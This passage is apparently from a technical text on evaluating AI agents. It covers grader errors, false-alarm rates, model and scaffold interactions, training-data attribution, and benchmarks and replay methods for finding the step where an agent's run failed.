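Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the results of 45 published papers using their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a December 2025 review by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team of the results of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The automatic grader had recorded ten failures. In some, it had penalised tiny rounding differences or rejected a valid reading of a vague question. One task was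 impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. After corrections, two failures remained, and the score rose from 78% to 95%.

Most of these errors had gone unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Evaluators therefore have to recheck the grading as systems improve. They should also check some passes, since a review limited to failures can only raise the score.

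Crashes and missing software also cause false failures. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs for obstacles in the test environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with an obstacle | Successful runs with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% | 28.0% |
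| CORE-Bench (reproducing papers) | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Hugging Face reports that roughly 40% of all runs on two benchmarks met an obstacle, but the original result concerns failed runs on three. The obstacles may not have caused those failures. On SciCode, more than a quarter of the successful runs also met one. On AssistantBench, the search counted obstacles only in runs that ended without a final answer, so successful runs could hardly be counted as having one. Kapoor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or only to the next error. Finding out requires restoring the run and correcting one step, which is a method for diagnosing individual runs.

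Some causes of failure are hard to detect from the results. If an agent reaches a provider's request limit and doesn't retry, the benchmark may count this as a wrong answer. One service that forwards requests to several providers could, by default, run the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. An evaluator who logs every error message and the provider behind each call can rule out such causes without paying for new runs.

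### When most reported failures are false alarms

A grader that is right about nearly every reply can still be wrong about most of the failures it reports. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies contain a real failure. The grader detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. It finds 9 of the 10 failures and also flags about 100 good replies, so only 9 of 109 flagged replies, about 8%, are real failures. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

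pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the true failure rate, d is the share of failures that the grader detects, and f is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags.

Detecting every failure would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. The airline could also have a second grader read the 109 flagged replies. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 real failures and almost no false alarms would remain. But two graders built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If the second grader repeats half of the first grader's false alarms, only 14% of the remaining flags are correct. It is safer for the airline's staff to read all 109 replies, which would take about 18 hours at ten minutes each.

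A grader's record on common behaviour is a poor guide to its value for rare behaviour. When Kapoor and colleagues had people check 49 flags for violated instructions on AssistantBench, 87% were correct. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 60% of runs, and a grader detects 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 20% of the other runs. Then 87% of its flags would also be correct. If the behaviour occurred in 1% of runs, only about 4% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

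### Changing the model or the scaffold

Once the evaluator has confirmed a failure, the simplest experiment is to change one component, keep the rest fixed and run the same cases again. Both versions need repeated runs, because a request that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row even if the change had no effect.

The model and the scaffold are usually the easiest components to swap. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model did so only with a special set-up. With the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Both scores measure the model and scaffold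 together.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the preceding model. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
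| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort shifted the score by as much as 45 points with the standard scaffold, but by about 3 with the adapted one. An evaluator who studied reasoning effort with only one scaffold would misjudge its effect with the other.

The adapted scaffold both preserves reasoning and condenses conversations, so these results do not show which change mattered more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) leaves the same question open for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing each setting separately would answer it.

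The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the scaffold (or "harness"), because the model also mattered a great deal. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with a different scaffold would mix the effects of model and scaffold.

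ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. Scores from the standard scaffold show how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, and scores from the adapted scaffold show what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. A buyer also needs a score from the scaffold it intends to use.

### Dividing the credit when components interact

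Suppose the airline replaces both the model and the scaffold of its assistant, and the success rate rises from 40% to 70%. It then tests the new model with the old scaffold, and the old model with the new scaffold.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

If the airline changes the model first, the model adds 10 points and the scaffold then adds 20. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 5 points and the model then adds 25. The model's share of the 30-point gain is therefore 10 or 25 points, depending on the order.

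The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over all possible orders:

model: (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points

scaffold: (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 points.

The shares add up to the full 30 points. But the two changes together gain 15 points more than the sum of their separate gains (30 − 10 − 5), and averaging splits this extra gain equally between them, which is a convention about fairness. No experiment could show that half of it belongs to the model, because the extra gain appears only when both changes are present.

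The shares also don't predict what any single change will do. An airline that adopts only the new model gains 10 points, not 17.5, and one that adopts both changes and then returns to the old scaffold loses 20. The four original scores are more useful than the shares for practical decisions.

The shares are also subject to sampling error. With 500 independent runs of each version, each share has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. The difference between the two shares always equals the difference between the two mixed versions, which is 5 points here, with a margin of error of about 6.2 points. Because that margin is larger than the difference, the airline could not yet say that the model contributed more than the scaffold.

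Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. If six components each have an old and a new version, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, running 500 cases five times each would cost $4,600 per combination, or about $294,000 in all. Evaluators therefore usually have to limit their tests to the pairs of components they suspect of interacting.

Results on CORE-Bench show that changing one component at a time can be badly misleading. The leaderboard's team compared its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores below predate the manual corrections and come from the team's post and the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*.

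| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

An evaluator who started with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent and changed only the model would have seen the score fall from 51.1% to 42.2%. Changing only the scaffold would have lowered it by the same amount. Making both changes raises the score to 77.8%. The Shapley value of each change is 13.3 points, although either change alone lowers the score.

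These are single runs on 45 tasks, and each fall is four tasks, so the falls could be chance. Opus 4.5's results with the two scaffolds differ by 16 tasks, which would rarely happen by chance. The team is unsure of the reason. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would test the second explanation.

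### How often simple blame works

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied interactions on a much larger scale. They ran 1,872 test cases from nine benchmarks with four models, four levels of scaffold, three computing budgets and four choices of "skill" (a reusable set of written instructions). Their main results come from 718,848 runs, and each comparison changes one factor and keeps the cases the same.

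A formula that added a separate effect for each model, skill and scaffold explained about 73% of the variation in scores for combinations not used to fit it. Allowing pairs of factors to interact raised this to 81%. Because separate effects account for most of the variation, evaluators who can test only one change at a time can still learn something useful. But interactions can be large. An 18-word skill requesting the shortest possible answer raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 66.2 points on one reading test with a minimal scaffold, but by 2.2 points with a scaffold that already specified the form of the answer and reported errors.

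Another result shows why evaluators should read failed runs before blaming the model. Jin and colleagues took a skill developed with Qwen3.5-9B and gave it to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, Sol's score fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. But 74.1% of its responses still contained a correct answer, compared with 76.8% without the skill. The skill had led Sol to write a worksheet of extracted facts in the field where the grader expected only the answer.

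They also tested whether the type of failure predicts the repair. Before looking at any repaired runs, they labelled each failure and assigned it a remedy. For failures in carrying out a task, such as a tool error, a richer scaffold raised the success rate by 9.6 points more than the other remedies did on average. For failures of knowledge or reasoning, a stronger model raised it by 64.5 points more than the other remedies did. For failures to follow a procedure, adding a skill had no clear advantage. In about 60% of the comparisons, no single change they tried led to success.

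A successful repair is weaker evidence about the cause of a failure than it seems. Switching to a stronger model fixed the most runs for every type of failure, including those that began with a tool error, because a capable model can often work around faults in other components. If a new model stops the airline's wrong refunds, the refund tool may still be returning bad data.

### Varying the user and the setting

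The same swapping method applies to the user and the setting. Suppose the assistant mishandles a message from a first-time flyer on a day with heavy delays. The evaluator keeps the assistant fixed and tests three changes, one at a time. First, an experienced call-centre agent rewrites the message without adding any facts. Second, the evaluator adds the booking number that the passenger left out of the original message. Third, the evaluator reruns the original message with the booking system at normal speed. The change that stops the failure suggests whether the wording, the missing information or the setting was responsible. The evaluator can also combine the changes to test whether these factors interact.

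Each version needs repeated runs, because, as Schwartz and Waters point out, differences between users and randomness in the model compound each other. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 60% of runs across two equally common wordings of a request. It might succeed 60% of the time with each, or 90% of the time with one and 30% with the other. One run per wording can't distinguish these possibilities. With enough runs, the evaluator can split the variance in the second case:

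total variance: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

between wordings: ((0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.6)²)/2 = 0.09

within wordings: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7)/2 = 0.15.

The wording accounts for 37.5% of the variance, which a clearer booking form might remove. If both wordings had a 60% success rate, a new form would probably have no effect.

Many evaluations use a language model to play the user, which adds another possible cause of failure. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from τ-bench in which the simulated customer asked for a refund although its instructions were to keep the reservation. An agent that grants that request will fail the test. The evaluator should check the simulated customer's messages before blaming the agent.

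Real users can change a test result far more than rewording does. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

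The models' medical knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the loss came from the conversation. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some received a correct suggestion but did not use it. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and a newer model might ask better questions. Its participants were also acting out someone else's illness. The loss may therefore differ with newer models or real patients, but a test that gives the model a complete description of the problem still cannot measure it.

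The airline could separate the effects of expertise and setting by giving the same ten travel problems to call-centre staff and first-time flyers, and randomly assigning half of each group to a simulated day of delays. If both groups do worse on the delay day by the same amount, the setting is the more likely cause. If only the first-time flyers do worse, the effect of the setting depends on expertise, and an average over all users would hide this.

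### Tracing a failure to training data

Suppose the airline's assistant quotes last year's baggage fee in every setting, however the question is worded. The software around the model may be giving it an outdated help page, which the airline can check by replacing the page. If the assistant still quotes the old fee, the model may have learned it in training. A search of the training data can find documents that state the old fee, but it does not show that any of them caused the answer.

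The direct test is to remove the suspected documents, train the model again and see whether the failure disappears. Training involves randomness, so the evaluator needs several models trained with the documents and several trained without them. Another set, trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen documents, would show whether removing any documents has the same effect. This is practical for an airline that has fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of its own conversations. Training a frontier model costs too much to do this for most failures.

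Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang brought them from classical statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss, or error, over n examples. If the evaluator removes one example z, the parameters change by approximately

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which measures how the loss on z changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of the loss on a particular answer estimates how much removing z would change the loss on that answer.

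For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, predicts a baggage fee by averaging ten training examples. Nine give the current fee of €50 and one gives an old fee of €150, so the model predicts €60. With the loss L(z) = (θ − z)²/2, H is 1 and the gradient for the old example is 60 − 150 = −90. The formula estimates that removing the old example would change the prediction by −90/10 = −€9, to €51. Retraining without it gives €50.

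The error grows when the evaluator removes more data. If two of the ten examples give the old fee, the model predicts €70. The two estimated effects add up to −€16, which gives a prediction of €54, but retraining without those examples still gives €50. The error is larger because the approximation assumes a small change, and here the evaluator removes a fifth of the data.

The estimate is much harder to make for large neural networks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods replace it with a simplified version. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is generally untrue of large models.

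Ilyas and Engstrom tested such methods in *MAGIC* (2025) by removing random sets of training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual changes in the model's outputs with the predicted ones. For large neural networks, they found that existing methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the actual changes. Their own method, which calculates how each example affects the result throughout training, was nearly as accurate as possible. The calculation takes more computing than training the model once, and the evaluator has to repeat it for each behaviour to be explained. It also requires the original training data and a training run that can be reproduced exactly, which a customer such as the airline would not have for a commercial model.

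Even an exact measure of one document's influence can mislead when many documents contain the same fact. If 10,000 web pages list the old fee, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero, although together they caused the error. The evaluator has to define the group of documents and then estimate the effect of removing all of them. It often takes less work to put the current fee in the assistant's instructions and test whether the error stops, but this can fix the error without showing where it came from.

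### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models trained on the same data can pass the same tests and still behave differently in use. This is called underspecification. The training data and the tests allow several solutions, and chance events in training determine which one each model learns.

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random aspects of the training, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

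Today's models are far more capable, and this mistake is no longer a useful test of them. The problem can still arise wherever two rules give the same answers on the available data. Suppose the airline fine-tunes its assistant twice on past refunds, in which every cheap ticket was non-refundable. One version learns to check the fare conditions, and the other learns to check the price. Both pass 96% of the tests. When the airline starts selling cheap flexible tickets, the second version refuses refunds that customers are owed.

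This complicates the search for a cause in the training data. No single document caused the second version to use the price, and training it again on the same data might remove the fault by chance. If retraining is the only repair, it therefore needs testing with several random starts. The data lacked cases in which the two rules disagree, and adding some to both the training data and the tests would address the fault directly.

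A coarse scoring rule can similarly hide differences, even when nothing is wrong with the training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Two agents can therefore have the same accuracy but present very different risks. Recording the type of failure separately solves this without adding test cases.

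When nobody knows which rules a model might have learned, the airline can run two versions that have similar scores on the same set of 10,000 real requests and look for cases where their actions differ. If they differ on 3% of the requests, staff have 300 to read, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. Some differences will be random, so the airline should also run each version twice on the same requests to see how often its own actions change. The comparison will miss any fault that both versions share, such as an outdated fee that both learned from the same data.

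## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

Comparing models and scaffolds over many runs shows which changes raise the success rate, but it doesn't explain why an agent issued a particular wrong refund. A run can have dozens of steps, and an engineer who wants to prevent another wrong refund has to find the step that led to this one.

### Two rules for assigning blame

Much of the research on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who studied systems in which several agents take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step t of a failed run. Keep the steps before t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later steps so that they follow correctly from it. Call the result τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

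Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

Suppose the airline divides its assistant's work among several agents, and a passenger asks for a refund that the fare rules allow.

1. A planning agent passes the request on.
2. A research agent reports that the fare is non-refundable, without having looked it up.
3. A writing agent drafts a refusal based on that report.
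4. A checking agent, whose job is to compare each draft with the fare rules, approves it.
5. The assistant sends the refusal.

Correcting step 2 would have led to the refund. Correcting step 4 would have too, because the checking agent would have sent the draft back. Both are decisive errors, and the earliest-error rule assigns the failure to the research agent, whose error at step 2 came first.

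In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. They consider a run recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching the mistake. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, so they blame the verifier.

Both rules are hard to apply literally to language models. Chen and colleagues formally define failure as inevitable only if every possible continuation fails. The assistant might look up the fare at step 5, so a strict reading would move the blame to that step. The earliest-error rule assumes that everything goes right after the correction, but a real agent may make further mistakes. In practice, annotators apply both rules by reading the run and imagining what would have happened.

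The choice of rule also doesn't determine what to fix. This failure occurs only when the research agent invents a rule and the checking agent misses it, so halving either agent's error rate would halve the number of wrong refusals. The airline can start with whichever agent is cheaper to improve.

### What people and models find by reading a run

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three settled those cases by discussion.

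The researchers then had language models look for the same steps using three methods. In the first, the model read the whole record at once. In the second, it went through the steps in order and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it repeatedly split the record in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Zhang and colleagues judged that even the reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not good enough for practical use.

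Missing information was part of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, contains complete records of 220 failures. Their best method that only reads the record identified the right step in 30% of cases when given complete records, and in 17% when given only the agents' outputs. When the method could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it identified the right step in 33% of cases, only about six more failures.

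Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from October 2026 on parts of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra named the labelled step in 33 of 63 short runs (52%), which average 9 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 11 of 28 long runs (39%), which average 29 steps. The test sets are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 40% to 64% for the short runs and 24% to 58% for the long ones. Opus 4.8 named the correct step in only one more long run than the newer Opus 5.

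Small models' internal signals may also contain more information about a failure than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these signals from several open models. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier found the step labelled as the mistake in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But because it is trained on labelled failures, it also learns any errors in the labels.

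### Why labels are a weak standard

Even experts with complete records often disagree about the step where a run went wrong. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In the first round of labels for TraceElephant, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

A method can also score well by picking the position where the labels usually fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failed runs of open models on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In three groups of these runs, a rule that always names the last step, regardless of what the run contains, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still possible, for instance by handing the customer to a human. No single step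 had ruined the run, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes these figures as a finding about existing test sets in general, but the figures apply only to those three groups. The last-step rule was right 15% of the time for a Qwen model whose failures more often came from harmful changes to the database, and it is right 12% of the time on the long runs in Who&When. On the short runs in Who&When, the best simple rule is always naming the first step, which is right 16% of the time. The newest models clearly beat both Who&When scores, but the best original result on the long runs was 8.8%, below the last-step rule's 12%.

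Naagarajan and Streif also checked 596 failed runs for a decisive step, meaning the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11%. The last-step rule did little better than chance on failures with such a step. The share of failures with a decisive step depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of a newer version of the benchmark.

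A model can lose points just because it doesn't know the labelling convention. When the researchers told a Mistral model that the decisive step of an abandoned task is the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for answers that miss by one step. Its labels mark the action that caused the error, while some models seem to name the observation that revealed it.

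One way to get firmer labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives much better evidence that the labelled step mattered. But the test set then consists of failures that a single error can produce, which may not be typical of failures that arise on their own.

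### Measuring where the chance of success falls

Counterfactual replay means restoring a run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue, to see whether the outcome changes. A simpler experiment changes nothing and measures how often the agent succeeds from each point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history hₜ of its first t steps. The loss at step t is

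V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses across the steps add up to that rate.

This lets the airline divide the blame between its research and checking agents. Suppose the assistant succeeds 80% of the time from the start of step 2 and 80% of the time after the checking agent catches an invented rule, but always fails if that agent misses the rule.

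| | Checker catches 10% of invented rules | Checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before step 2 | 80% | 80% |
| After the research agent invents the rule | 8% | 72% |
| After the checking agent approves the draft | 0% | 0% |
| Loss at the research agent's step | 72 points | 8 points |
| Loss at the checking agent's step | 8 points | 72 points |

The record of the failed run is the same in both columns, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading it.

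Shen and colleagues measured such curves for 47 failed programming runs by an open Qwen model, using 15,576 continuations. They also asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the measured chance of success fell most. At 66% of the labelled steps, it did not fall. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, the measured change can easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, so some of these steps may have had small effects. But of the 95 different steps tested, only 4 showed a fall of at least 20 points.

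The two newest of these models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator reported one in only 1 of the 10. But the researchers also tested steps that the annotator had labelled as mistakes, and the chance of success did not fall at half of them.

In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the drop in the agent's chance of success. The chance fell over many steps, so there is no good way to say which one was decisive. In 35 of the runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. It often came at an ordinary step, such as a file search, where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. The models that read the records were more likely to pick the later edit that put this diagnosis into the code.

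The curves can also help decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues started 240 fresh runs, each limited to the number of steps the original run had left when the curve favoured a restart. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. They estimated that restarting at the step a model labelled as the mistake would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would also interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

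Each curve took 331 continuations on average. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, that would cost about $600, or somewhat less because a continuation is shorter than a full run. An airline might pay that to investigate one very expensive mistake, but not every wrong refund. In simulations based on the measured curves, the method identified the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, so errors in the curves may explain some of the disagreement with the labels.

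Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, changes one step at a time. The program returns to the state before step k, lets the model choose its action again, and runs forward several times. But repeating step k also repeats everything after it. If the airline repeated step 1, the passenger would often get the refund, but only because the research agent had a second chance too. Shah therefore selects the last step where choosing again still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment.

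In the airline example, that step is the checking agent's if the agent catches 90% of invented rules. If it catches 10%, repeating its step leads to success only 8% of the time, and all 20 continuations would fail 19% of the time. The answer could then depend on how many continuations the engineer runs. Shah's method found the right steps in small artificial models with known causes, and in one of them Shapley shares correctly split the blame between two interacting steps. Shah reports no such check on real agents' failures.

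### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, tests the proposed repair instead of using the labels. It simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents handle tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A program checks the final records, including whether refunds are correct to the cent. Each diagnosis goes through five steps.

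1. The diagnosing model reads the complete record of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The program restores the back office to its state just before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues on its own, five times.
4. The program restores the same state again, carries out the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five more times.
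5. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the original action.

The subtraction removes successes the agent would have had anyway. When the program restarted runs at a random step with the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the subtraction, a worthless diagnosis would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the required email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure, and these are some of their answers.

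| Replacement | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (Grok 4.7 and six others) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

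Five continuations are too few to judge a single diagnosis. Even if the replacement made no difference, a gap as large as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 would arise about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The benchmark gets its precision by averaging over many failures.

Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest score, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not give a reliable ranking. The models' settings also differed. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose by 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised that setting. Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model. Some of those runs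 may have contained several independent mistakes, which one replacement cannot correct.

Scoring by labels would have ranked the models differently. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models most often, choosing the same step in 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth at repairing them. Always blaming the last step also worked poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 when it had to choose the last step, compared with +45.2 when it could choose any step.

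The 62 failures are not typical of what a deployed system produces. They all come from small models, 41 of them from a single model. A failure qualified only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the same task and rarely recovered when the program restarted it. With a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and none of those met the second condition. ReplayRCA therefore provides little evidence about occasional failures, which may be most of the failures of a good assistant.

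### Repairing a run without finding the cause

A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosing model found the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 can repair the run, and so can making it pay the right amount at step 40. Both repairs get full credit, but only the first suggests why the agent chose the wrong amount.

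The run with the faulty email is another example. Three of five attempts succeeded after the agent looked up an order at step 34, although the recorded fault was in an email nine steps later. The extra information may have helped, or the agent may have written a better email when it tried again.

A capable diagnosing model can also do part of the task itself. If it calculates the correct refund and inserts the payment, the run succeeds even though the original agent would make the same mistake again. When Jin and colleagues swapped whole components, they similarly found that a stronger model repaired the most runs, whatever had caused the failure. An engineer who wants a lasting repair should therefore apply the proposed change, such as an instruction to read the refund policy first, to the system and test it on new cases.

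A working repair may be enough for an operator with a customer waiting, but the cause matters more to an evaluator who wants to predict which other requests will fail. An assistant that skips the refund policy will probably get other refunds wrong, while one that mistyped an amount may not.

### Whether the restored run is the same run

Replay also depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one exactly, but restarted the random number generator from the original run's seed. A fixed program, rather than a language model, then continued from each state. Of the 24 continuations, 9 differed from the live run when 5% of tool calls failed, and 20 differed when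 20% failed.

The saved state did not include the generator's position in its sequence of random numbers. The live run had already used some of those numbers by the time of the snapshot, but the restored copy started again from the first, so different tool calls failed. Saving and restoring the generator's position removed all the differences.

Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed this error. Five restored copies of the same state always matched, because all of them started at the same wrong position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the error only by comparing the copies with the live run. They recommend that anyone who uses replay to explain a failure first measure how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run.

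The differences never changed the final grade in this test, but the program retried every failed call, usually until it succeeded. A language model might give up after an error or try something else. Nobody has yet measured how much these differences affect how real agents behave.

The number of replays that count as faithful also depends on what the evaluator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps.

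| What had to match | Stated settings | Random generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and test results only | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the extra mismatches in the first row came from harmless text, such as the expiry time of a login token. But differences can remain even when all three match. In one case, both reconstructions passed every check, but when Liu and Lu then ran the same additional program in each, a login token that worked in one was no longer valid in the other. The list of cancelled tokens was not in the database they had compared.

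ReplayRCA avoids much of this problem because its back office contains no randomness, and the program confirms that every earlier observation is identical before it changes anything. Ordinary software is harder to replay. Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of 94 programming runs, even though each ran in an isolated container without a network connection. The other 24 printed values that changed from one run to the next.

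### Systems that cannot be restored

A run is even harder to reproduce on a live airline system. The assistant cannot unsend an email, and by the time an engineer investigates, another passenger may have taken the seat. The airline may also not control the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same answer, whereas all 34 did on a model they ran themselves.

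With a hosted model, one successful replay after a change is weak evidence. The engineer has to compare success rates over repeated continuations with and without the change. If the change raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, about 20 continuations of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

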